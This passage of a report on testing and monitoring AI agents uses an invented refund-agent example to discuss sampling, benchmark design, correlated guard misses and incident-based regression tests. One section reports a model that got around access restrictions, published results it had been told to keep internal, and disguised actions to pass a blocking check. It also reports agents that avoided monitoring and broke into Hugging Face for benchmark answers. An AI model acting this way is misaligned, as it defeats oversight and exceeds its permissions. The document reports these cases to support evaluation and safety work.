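The team could also sample more heavily where it expects failures. Suppose 5,000 of the unflagged sessions are orders with several items, and reviewers read 500 of those and 500 of the other 45,000. They find 12 failures in the first group and none in the second. That suggests about 120 failures a month in the first group. But by the 3/n rule, the failure rate in the second group could still be as high as 0.6%, or 270 failures a month. Heavier sampling finds more examples to learn from, but most of the failures could still be in the larger group.

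These estimates all assume that reviewers recognise every failure they read. If they recognise only 80%, the estimate based on three failures found in 1,000 sessions rises from 150 a month to about 190.

METR ran a similar check in its code study. Maintainers reviewed mainly the AI-written changes that had passed an automated grader, and METR counted those that failed as unacceptable. To test this assumption, METR also gave maintainers 31 rejected changes, covering 27 software issues. The grader had rejected valid work for one of the 27 issues, or 3.7%. With so few issues, the true share could be as high as about 19%, but it is unlikely to be a majority.

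Anthropic recommends reading a sample of transcripts every week, though it gives no sample size. Reviewers can use one random sample to check for every failure type they can recognise from a single session.

### What the benchmark rewards

A benchmark changes the agent as well as measuring it, because a team usually keeps the prompts and models that score best. When Anthropic built a benchmark for web searches by its chat assistant, it included questions that call for a search, such as one about the weather, and questions the assistant should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. With only the first kind, the team could have ended up with an assistant that searches for almost everything. Finding the right balance took many rounds of changes to both the prompt and the tests. Anthropic doesn't publish the scores.

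The shop could easily make the same mistake. If every customer in its benchmark is owed a refund, an agent that always pays scores 100%, and if none is, an agent that always refuses scores 100%. With 100 valid claims and 100 invalid ones, both agents score 50%.

A balanced benchmark doesn't directly estimate the error rate in use, though. Suppose the agent wrongly refuses 2% of valid claims and wrongly pays 20% of invalid ones. Its error rate is 11% on the balanced benchmark, but if 90% of real claims are valid, its error rate with customers is 3.8% (0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20%). As with a guard's false-positive rates, the team should report the two rates separately.

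The agent could also avoid mistakes by passing difficult claims to employees. The benchmark should therefore include claims that the agent ought to settle itself, and should count unnecessary handovers as failures.

Failure types left to guards create a different problem, because they may not affect the benchmark score. Suppose the shop compares two prompts. With the first, the agent scores 92% and attempts 20 unapproved refunds a month. With the second, it scores 94% and attempts 200. The limit in the payment tool stops nearly all of these attempts, so the shop chooses the second prompt. Ten times as many customers then have to wait for an employee, and any gap in the limit costs ten times as much. This argument is based on incentives, not a measured effect, but it is a good reason to report the raw failure rate of every guarded type before each release.

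The team should also set a maximum rate for each of these types, and a better score elsewhere should not make up for exceeding it. Rabanser and colleagues similarly leave safety out of their overall reliability score, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% could still have an excellent average. They treat any decline in safety as a separate, hard constraint.

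Even a separate safety score can hide important differences. Rabanser and colleagues calculate theirs as:

safety = 1 − (share of runs with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

Rabanser and colleagues give a low-severity violation a weight of 0.25 and a high-severity one a weight of 1, so an agent with minor violations in 4% of runs and an agent with severe violations in 1% both score 0.99. Most teams would much prefer the first agent. The researchers also report frequency and severity separately, and a team that uses a score like this should read both.

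It is also risky for the team to treat fewer interventions as an improvement. If it keeps changing the prompt until the guard blocks less, the agent may have improved, or it may be making mistakes the guard doesn't detect. Tests with the guard off can show which happened if their graders are independent of the guard. The audit sample provides a second check.

### Averages that hide where the agent fails

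An average can also hide a group of requests that the agent nearly always gets wrong. Suppose customers with two accounts make up 0.5% of the refund agent's sessions, and the agent opens the wrong account every time. If it succeeds in 95% of other sessions, its overall success rate is about 94.5%. The team probably wouldn't notice the half-point drop, but about 250 customers a month would have almost no chance of getting the right decision.

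In one of the production examples that Pandey describes without publishing data, a system that matched clients to records sometimes chose a near-duplicate, and every later step treated that choice as correct. Each step passed its own checks, and the operators took several days to discover the problem.

There is better evidence that an agent's success can depend on conditions that a single score doesn't reflect. In the tests by Rabanser and colleagues, many models did worse on reworded instructions with the same meaning, and the size of the drop varied substantially between models. A shop that tests each complaint in only one wording could therefore choose an agent that does badly with customers who write differently.

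Breaking down the results by wording, order type or customer group can reveal such problems, but it also produces false leads. If the team compares 20 groups at the usual 95% level, about one will look unusual by chance even if the agent treats them all the same. The team should test any suspicious group again with new requests before changing the agent.

Boston and colleagues argue that averages mostly reflect common, easy cases and so hide rare, serious failures. The reasoning is sound, but the 87% average accuracy in their example is an illustrative figure rather than a measured one.

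### Claimed gaps between benchmarks and production

Some publications put a single number on how much worse agents perform in production than in benchmarks, often 37%. Firstsource's company blog post *The benchmark is the demo. Production is the test* presents this figure as the central finding of an evaluation framework called CLEAR.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Mehta, 2025), the original paper on CLEAR, doesn't support that description. Mehta tested six agents on 300 tasks but didn't measure the 37% gap, which he attributes to a 2024 Amazon Web Services paper whose authors he lists incorrectly. That paper, *Towards Effective GenAI Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Shu, Das and colleagues, 2024), tested groups of cooperating agents on 90 handcrafted scenarios. Its abstract reports success rates on those scenarios but no comparison with production. Mehta also doesn't explain whether the 37% is a relative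 difference or one in percentage points. The figure is therefore not a sound basis for a team to adjust its own benchmark scores.

CLEAR's scores had a correlation of 0.83 with 15 specialists' ratings of whether the agents seemed ready to deploy, compared with 0.41 for accuracy alone. Mehta claims that CLEAR predicts "production success", but nobody measured how the agents performed afterwards.

Solozobov warns that claims about deployment gaps often spread through secondary summaries that leave out what the original percentage measured. The survey figures he collected for the share of companies with agents in production range from 2% to 57.3%, depending on what counts as production.

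METR's study compared how the automated grader of the benchmark SWE-bench Verified and project maintainers judged the same AI-written code changes. After METR adjusted for the maintainers' rejections of human-written changes, the grader's pass rate was on average 24 percentage points higher than the maintainers', with a standard error of 2.7. Maintainers rejected changes for poor code quality, for breaking other code, and sometimes for failing to solve the original problem.

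METR's study doesn't measure the gap between testing and production, because the maintainers reviewed old issues and made hypothetical decisions, and the agents couldn't respond to feedback. It covered three projects and five models, the newest from 2025. METR says the results don't show a fundamental limit on what agents can do. For the refund agent, the useful lesson is to have policy experts review some of the decisions that its automated grader accepts.

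Real use can also be hard to measure. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) studies a 19-day suspension of access to Claude Fable 5 under a US export control directive. It compares 297 Fable 5 users with 8,908 developers who used Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 10.8 points lower on another coding benchmark. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of code changes accepted within seven days by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95% interval −1.4 to +4.3). Five model upgrades produced no clear improvement in that share either.

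But the acceptance rate had little room to rise, because before the release of Fable 5, projects already accepted 92.7% of its future users' changes within seven days. In a sample of 2,019 changes, the submitter also accepted the change 95% of the time. A better model might have written better code without affecting the acceptance rate. The shop would have the same problem if it judged its agent by the share of refunds that bring no complaint, since that share is probably high already and is a poor measure of overpayments.

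### Why the miss rates of two layers don't simply multiply

Suppose the shop's tests miss 20% of failures, its guard misses 17%, and the team fixes everything the tests find. The share of failures that escape both is the product of the two rates, 3.4%, only if the tests and the guard miss cases independently. It can be as high as 17%, if the guard misses only cases that the tests also miss, or as low as zero, if the guard catches everything the tests miss.

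With t as the tests' miss rate, g as the guard's, and ρ as the correlation between their misses:

share that escapes = t·g + ρ·√(t(1 − t)·g(1 − g))

A correlation of only 0.3 raises the share from 3.4% to about 7.9%.

The offline tests and the runtime guard are likely to miss many of the same failures when a team builds both from the same failure register. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 failures, 100 belong to types that nobody listed, so the tests and the guard both miss them. Of the 900 listed failures, the tests miss another 100 and the guard another 70, which gives overall miss rates of 20% and 17%. If the misses among the listed failures are independent, about eight of those failures get past both layers. In total, about 108 failures escape, more than three times the 34 expected if all misses were independent.

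The guard then seems much worse in use than it did in testing. The tests have already removed 800 failures, and the 200 that remain include all the unlisted ones. The guard misses 108 of these, or 54%. Improving it on the listed types would achieve little, because even a guard that caught every listed failure would still miss 100.

Anthropic compares evaluation methods to the Swiss cheese model from safety engineering, which pictures each safeguard as a slice of cheese with holes. A failure gets through only if the holes line up. This is a good argument for using several methods, including having people read transcripts. But Anthropic's summary, that one layer catches what slips through another, is too optimistic when the layers share a blind spot, because adding a method that misses the same failures doesn't help much.

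The shop's checks are less likely to miss the same failures if they rely on different evidence. For example, a benchmark grader might compare the agent's decision with a policy expert's answer, while a nightly check compares refunds with prices in the order database. The people who write the benchmark requests should not be the ones who write the cases used to develop the guard.

A team can use prepared failures to measure how often the two layers miss the same listed cases, but not how many failures belong to types that nobody listed. For that, it needs failures from audit samples, complaints and incidents. It should check whether each one had an entry in the register, whether the benchmark contained a similar case, and whether the guard responded. If 12 of 20 escaped failures had no entry, the team will gain more from extending the register than from improving the guard's recall on listed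 types.

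## When to move a failure type from one to the other

A team has to assign most failure types to testing or monitoring before it has seen the agent fail much in real use. It may need to revise an assignment when a failure gets past both the tests and the runtime guard, or when the agent or its tools change. Published work mostly covers moves from monitoring into a benchmark, in which a live incident becomes a test case. The team usually keeps the monitor after adding the test.

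### Turning an incident into a test

Suppose the shop's nightly check finds the kettle session, in which the agent refunded $130 for the whole order instead of $40 for the cracked kettle. The customer's subject line was "refund for my order", but her message mentioned only the kettle. The team wants a test that will fail if a later version makes the same mistake.

The shop should first save the trace, along with the versions of the model, prompt, tools and guards. The trace alone isn't enough to recreate the session. *Trace2Eval* (2026), which describes a method for building tests from coding agents' real sessions, notes that a live trace records what the tools returned but not the complete state of the user's files and systems. The method reconstructs that state, replays the original tool calls in order and compares each result with the recorded one. The shop can do the same with a copy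 of its database. If the order lookup returns a different price from the one in the trace, the copy is still wrong.

The next step is to reduce the trace to the conditions needed to reproduce the failure. *VERSE* (2026), a method for improving the software around coding agents, accepts a shortened trace only if replaying it fails the same tests as the full trace. Of the 235 it accepted, 230 kept at least one of the agent's own edits. The other five failed without any edit by the agent, so they help little in finding which action was at fault. In the kettle session, the team can drop the last two calls, which came after the wrong payment, and then change the subject line to "cracked kettle". If the agent then refunds $40 nearly every time, the original subject line is part of the cause and has to stay in the test.

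The test also needs a grader. Anthropic recommends tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict, and a reference solution that passes every grader, to prove the task is solvable. It advises against requiring an exact sequence of tool calls, because agents often find valid routes that the test's designers didn't expect. But checking only the final answer is too lenient. In *BTS-AgentBench* (2026), a benchmark built from telemetry logs, 123 of 216 failed runs passed a final-answer check. For the kettle refund, the grader should check that the ledger shows one refund of $40 and that the email gives the same amount. It can ignore how many times the agent read the order.

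The team then has to confirm that the old version fails the test and the fixed one passes. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) shows what can happen without this check, though for ordinary software. The researchers planted faults in past code changes and had AI models write regression tests, which are meant to catch the return of old faults. The tests enforced 8.4–16.9% of the planted faults as correct behaviour, because the generators treat the code as correct and repair or discard tests that fail. Such a test passes while the fault is present and fails only once someone fixes it.

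One failed agent run before a fix and one clean run after it are weak evidence that the fix worked. If the old version repeats the mistake in 8 of 20 runs and the new one in none of 20, chance is an unlikely explanation (p ≈ 0.003 by Fisher's exact test). But if the old version makes the mistake only 10% of the time, there is still a 12% chance that 20 runs will all be clean after a useless fix.

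A fix in the agent's code is easier to test than a new prompt. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) presents a tool that records each model call, tool call and routing decision. A test can then replay some of the recorded results while running the changed code. One of the paper's six incidents is a refund whose amount was based on the order number, and the fix was to cap the amount. In all six, the test failed on the old code and passed on both the fix and a harmless edit. A comparison test that replayed every recorded result failed all three versions, because it never ran the new code.

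Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, fixes and checks together and used simulated models, so their results show that the mechanism works but don't measure how many real faults it would catch. The method also reuses the model's recorded decision, so the shop has to run the model again to find out whether a new prompt would have led to a $40 refund.

Finally, the team should add harmless variants, in case the fix makes the agent too cautious. A customer who returns both items should get $130. A customer who bought only a kettle and writes "refund for my order" should get $40 without answering extra questions. *Pioneer Agent* (2026), a system that retrains small models using production failures, adds cases the model already handles correctly to each set of failures, at 30–100% of the number of failures. For a small test suite, 30% is too low. It gives only six harmless cases for 20 failures,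 and even if the agent passes all six, its over-refusal rate could still be as high as 39%. If it passes 20 harmless cases, the upper limit falls to about 14%.

A suite of this kind can start small. Anthropic considers 20–50 tasks from real failures a good beginning, because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this process at a much larger scale. OpenAI allowed limited, monitored internal use of a model trained to work on its own for very long periods, and the model failed in ways that the pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. In one case, it kept trying for about an hour, where earlier models had given up, until it got around restrictions on outside access and published results that it had instructions to share only internally. In another, it disguised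 what it was doing to get past a check that had blocked it. Each step could look acceptable on its own, so judging one action at a time was no longer enough.

OpenAI paused access and built adversarial evaluations from the incidents. It also trained the model to remember instructions better during long runs and showed users more clearly what the model was doing. A new monitor reads the whole run so far and can pause it and alert the user, who decides whether the alarm was false.

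To check the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of internal environments in which the model had previously misbehaved. It says the safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions than before, and that it judged all the missed ones to be low severity. It then restored limited access and had observed no serious circumvention by 20 July 2026, several weeks later. OpenAI also says that doing better on the incident-based evaluations led to safer behaviour in production. If so, that is the best reason for other teams to build such tests.

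But the account gives no incident counts, catch rates or false-alarm rates, although OpenAI says the first version of the safeguards was deliberately conservative and that it is still reducing unnecessary interruptions. OpenAI also made several changes before it restored access, so even a measured improvement wouldn't show how much the evaluations contributed. OpenAI acknowledges that the model may not attempt the same action again in a replay, because of randomness and imperfect reconstruction. If the model made ten unwanted attempts originally and four in the replay, a monitor that stopped all four might still have missed some of the other six.

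The independent evidence is about OpenAI's internal monitoring in general, not its claim about incident-based evaluations. METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits, reviewed the monitoring between 21 July and 11 August. According to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*, they estimated that only about 75–94% of internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring. They also found ways agents could have avoided the monitoring. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses in its production safeguards, but the reviewers have not verified this. They assessed the system as it was up to and including 21 July, and agreed to publish only a broad summary.

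OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, posted on 18 August, cites a separate incident as evidence of growing risk. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get solutions to a cybersecurity benchmark. The break-in is a reason to doubt that tests built from one set of incidents will cover the next, though it doesn't directly contradict what OpenAI said about the long-running model. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from several companies acted against their users' intentions. It wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have outside researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones.

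### What should trigger a move

A team should reconsider an assignment when relevant conditions change, not only after an incident. Mirto and colleagues recommend stating in advance which changes would make a piece of evidence expire and what the team must then test again. The shop might write, "The agent attempts an unapproved refund in fewer than 2% of large claims. This result is valid for this model, this prompt and version 3 of the refund tool." If any of these changed, the shop would need a new test. Mirto and colleagues identify three recurring sources of such changes: the agent's memory and retrieved information, its tools, and its environment or workload. They regard turning signals of these changes into reliable triggers as an unsolved problem.

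*AGENTOPS01-BP03 Develop test scenarios that accurately capture failures of dependent components*, guidance from Amazon Web Services (AWS), offers a simpler routine. A team runs its failure tests whenever the agent's behaviour changes, blocks the release if results get worse, and adds new incidents to the tests at least quarterly. The tests should cover broken components, poor coordination between agents, and disruptions to business processes, such as a changed input format or a late approval. AWS says teams miss these disruptions most often, because every component still seems to work. The guidance promotes AWS's own products and reports no measurements of how well the routine works.

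A quarterly review would also be too slow by itself. If a format change caused 115 wrong refusals a week, the shop could wrongly refuse about 1,500 customers in a quarter. The events below should therefore prompt an immediate review:

| Trigger | Direction of the move | What to do first |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Every type goes back to the benchmark | Test with guards off, then recheck the monitors |
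| New tool or permission | Affected types go back to the start of the assignment | Look for new failure types and restrict access |
| Changed tool format | From live statistics to a regression test as well | Replay past sessions with the new format |
| A test that every version passes | From the main benchmark to a regression suite | Check that a faulty version still fails |
| A guard whose alarms are mostly false | From blocking to recording, if the guard costs more than it saves | Recalculate with the current failure rate |
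| A failure frequent enough to count offline | From monitoring alone to a benchmark as well | Build realistic cases and estimate the rate |

A new model can disrupt the monitor as well as the agent. *Recursive Governance* (2026) discusses monitors that compare an agent's reasoning with a record of its normal behaviour. A new model may reason differently, which can cause false alarms or make the team think failures are still covered when they aren't. The paper proposes suspending the agent until the team has built and validated a new record. For the refund agent, this would mean employees handling about 1,700 sessions a day, or roughly 140 hours of work at five minutes each. Keeping the old model in use while testing the new one takes far less work, as long as the provider still offers the old one.

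A tool update can change what a call does after the agent has made it. In *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026), researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol call a synthetic tool without naming a recipient, so the tool would use its default. They changed the default while the call was waiting for permission. All 12 calls held during such an update went to the new recipient. The same could happen at the shop if an employee approves a refund for one item and, before payment, an update makes the tool refund the whole order by default. The agent should state the item and amount in every call, and a guard should stop the payment if the tool's version has changed since the approval.

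If every version of an agent passes a test, the agent may have improved. Anthropic recommends moving such tests into a regression suite, where the pass rate should stay near 100% and a drop signals that something has broken. But the test may also have stopped working, which the team can check by running it on the version that caused the original incident or on one with a deliberate fault. The team shouldn't turn off a monitor just because the agent always passes the test, since 100 passing runs only rule out failure rates above about 3%.

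As the suite grows, the team may not be able to run every test after each small change. *CASPER* (2026) groups similar test cases and uses the agent's logs to prioritise the groups that a change is most likely to affect. After a change to the order tool, the shop could start with the cases that depend on dates and prices.

A guard whose alarms are mostly false can still be worth keeping, as in the earlier cost example, but the team should recalculate its value when the failure rate changes. Suppose a new model reduces the agent's attempts in that example from 30 a month to five. The guard would then prevent about $1,660 in losses a month and cost $3,000, a net loss of about $1,340. If the guard only recorded suspicious calls, the shop would avoid the $2,400 cost of false alarms and could resume blocking if the failure became more common.

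A benchmark of 500 representative trials is almost certain to show a failure that occurs in 1% of sessions, but has only a 39% chance of showing one that occurs in 0.1%. A benchmark can measure a failure that is still rare if an incident reveals what triggers it and the team can write requests that include the trigger.

### Limits of incident-based tests

Tests built from incidents favour failures that the team has already seen. Chawla and Koul measured this by making 192 small changes to the guards in their six incidents, and their tests caught 51. Of the 141 changes the tests missed, 110 had no effect on the one input that each recording contained, so no test based on the same recordings could have caught them. None of the missed changes let the recorded unsafe action through, but some might do so with other inputs.

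The team can vary the amounts, dates and wording in each incident, and keep reading randomly chosen sessions for other kinds of failure. The reading takes more time, about 42 hours for 500 sessions. The team should also score incident cases separately from representative ones.

Like replayed conversations, a recording also contains no response to an action the original agent didn't take. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes replaying saved investigations by giving a new model the old tool results. Without calling any live system, a team can then see how often the two models reach the same verdict, though agreement doesn't prove that either is right.

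*ReplayRCA* (2026) gets around the missing answers by restoring the environment to the moment before a chosen action, substituting another action, and letting the agent continue. As a control, it also repeats the process with the agent's original action, because the agent may recover on a second attempt anyway. If 14 of 20 runs succeed with the new action and 6 of 20 with the original, the substitution accounts for about 40 percentage points of the 70% success rate.

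The drawback is that a working copy of the environment takes effort to build. *ReplayRCA* requires a copy that always responds the same way to the same actions, and it checks that the copy reproduces every recorded result exactly. The shop's copy would have to include the orders and the old policy and tool versions, and keep the payment and email tools isolated.

Traces also contain private data. Chawla and Koul remove sensitive values before storing a recording but keep the structure their tests depend on. The shop could replace each real name, address and order number with an invented one and use it throughout the trace, so that the message still matches the database. It should then confirm that the old agent still fails, because the replacement may have removed the cause of the failure. At 15 minutes a case, preparing 80 cases would take 20 hours.

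Removing names may not be enough for sharing data with outsiders. OpenAI says AI companies usually can't give real conversations to independent researchers, and suggests public conversations as a substitute. The substitute protects users' privacy but makes the forecasts less accurate, as the earlier WildChat results showed.

### A failure type that moved

The refund agent's sixth failure type is a slow loss of accuracy after a tool changes its output. The shop originally relied on a format check and live statistics because it couldn't predict every change. In this invented history, customers have 30 days from delivery to return an item:

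| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 March | After an update, one warehouse's orders show the dispatch date in place of the delivery date. The format check accepts it as a valid date. |
| 16 March | The other warehouses install the update. |
| 23 March | The weekly statistics show that the agent refused 11% of claims, up from 10%. Employees read 100 refusals and find nine that counted the 30 days from dispatch. |
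| 24 March | Employees take over claims that the agent considers late. The team replays 40 valid claims made near the deadline. The agent wrongly refuses one with the old tool output and 34 with the new. |
| 26 March | The tool now labels both dates, and a revised prompt tells the agent to consult an employee if they differ. The agent refuses none of the 40 claims, but it also hands over 31 of 40 harmless variants. The team rejects this fix. |
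| 27 March | A second prompt tells the agent to count from delivery. The agent decides all 40 claims correctly, along with 39 of the 40 variants, some of which really are late. |
| 30 March | The team releases the second fix and adds all 80 cases to the regression suite. The live statistics stay on. |
| 11 May | A new model wrongly refuses six of the 40 claims in testing. The team corrects the prompt before release. |
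| 8 June | The live statistics show another rise in refusals, although the agent still passes the regression suite. The order tool has started leaving out items shipped separately, so the agent refuses claims for them. |

If the first warehouse handled a quarter of orders, the agent had wrongly refused about 200 customers by the time employees took over on 24 March. In May, the regression test prevented a similar mistake before it affected anyone. It couldn't detect the missing items in June because its cases covered only dates.

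Keeping the statistics takes little work. A weekly comparison at the usual 95% level would produce two or three false alarms a year, and reading 100 refusals after each one would take about eight hours.
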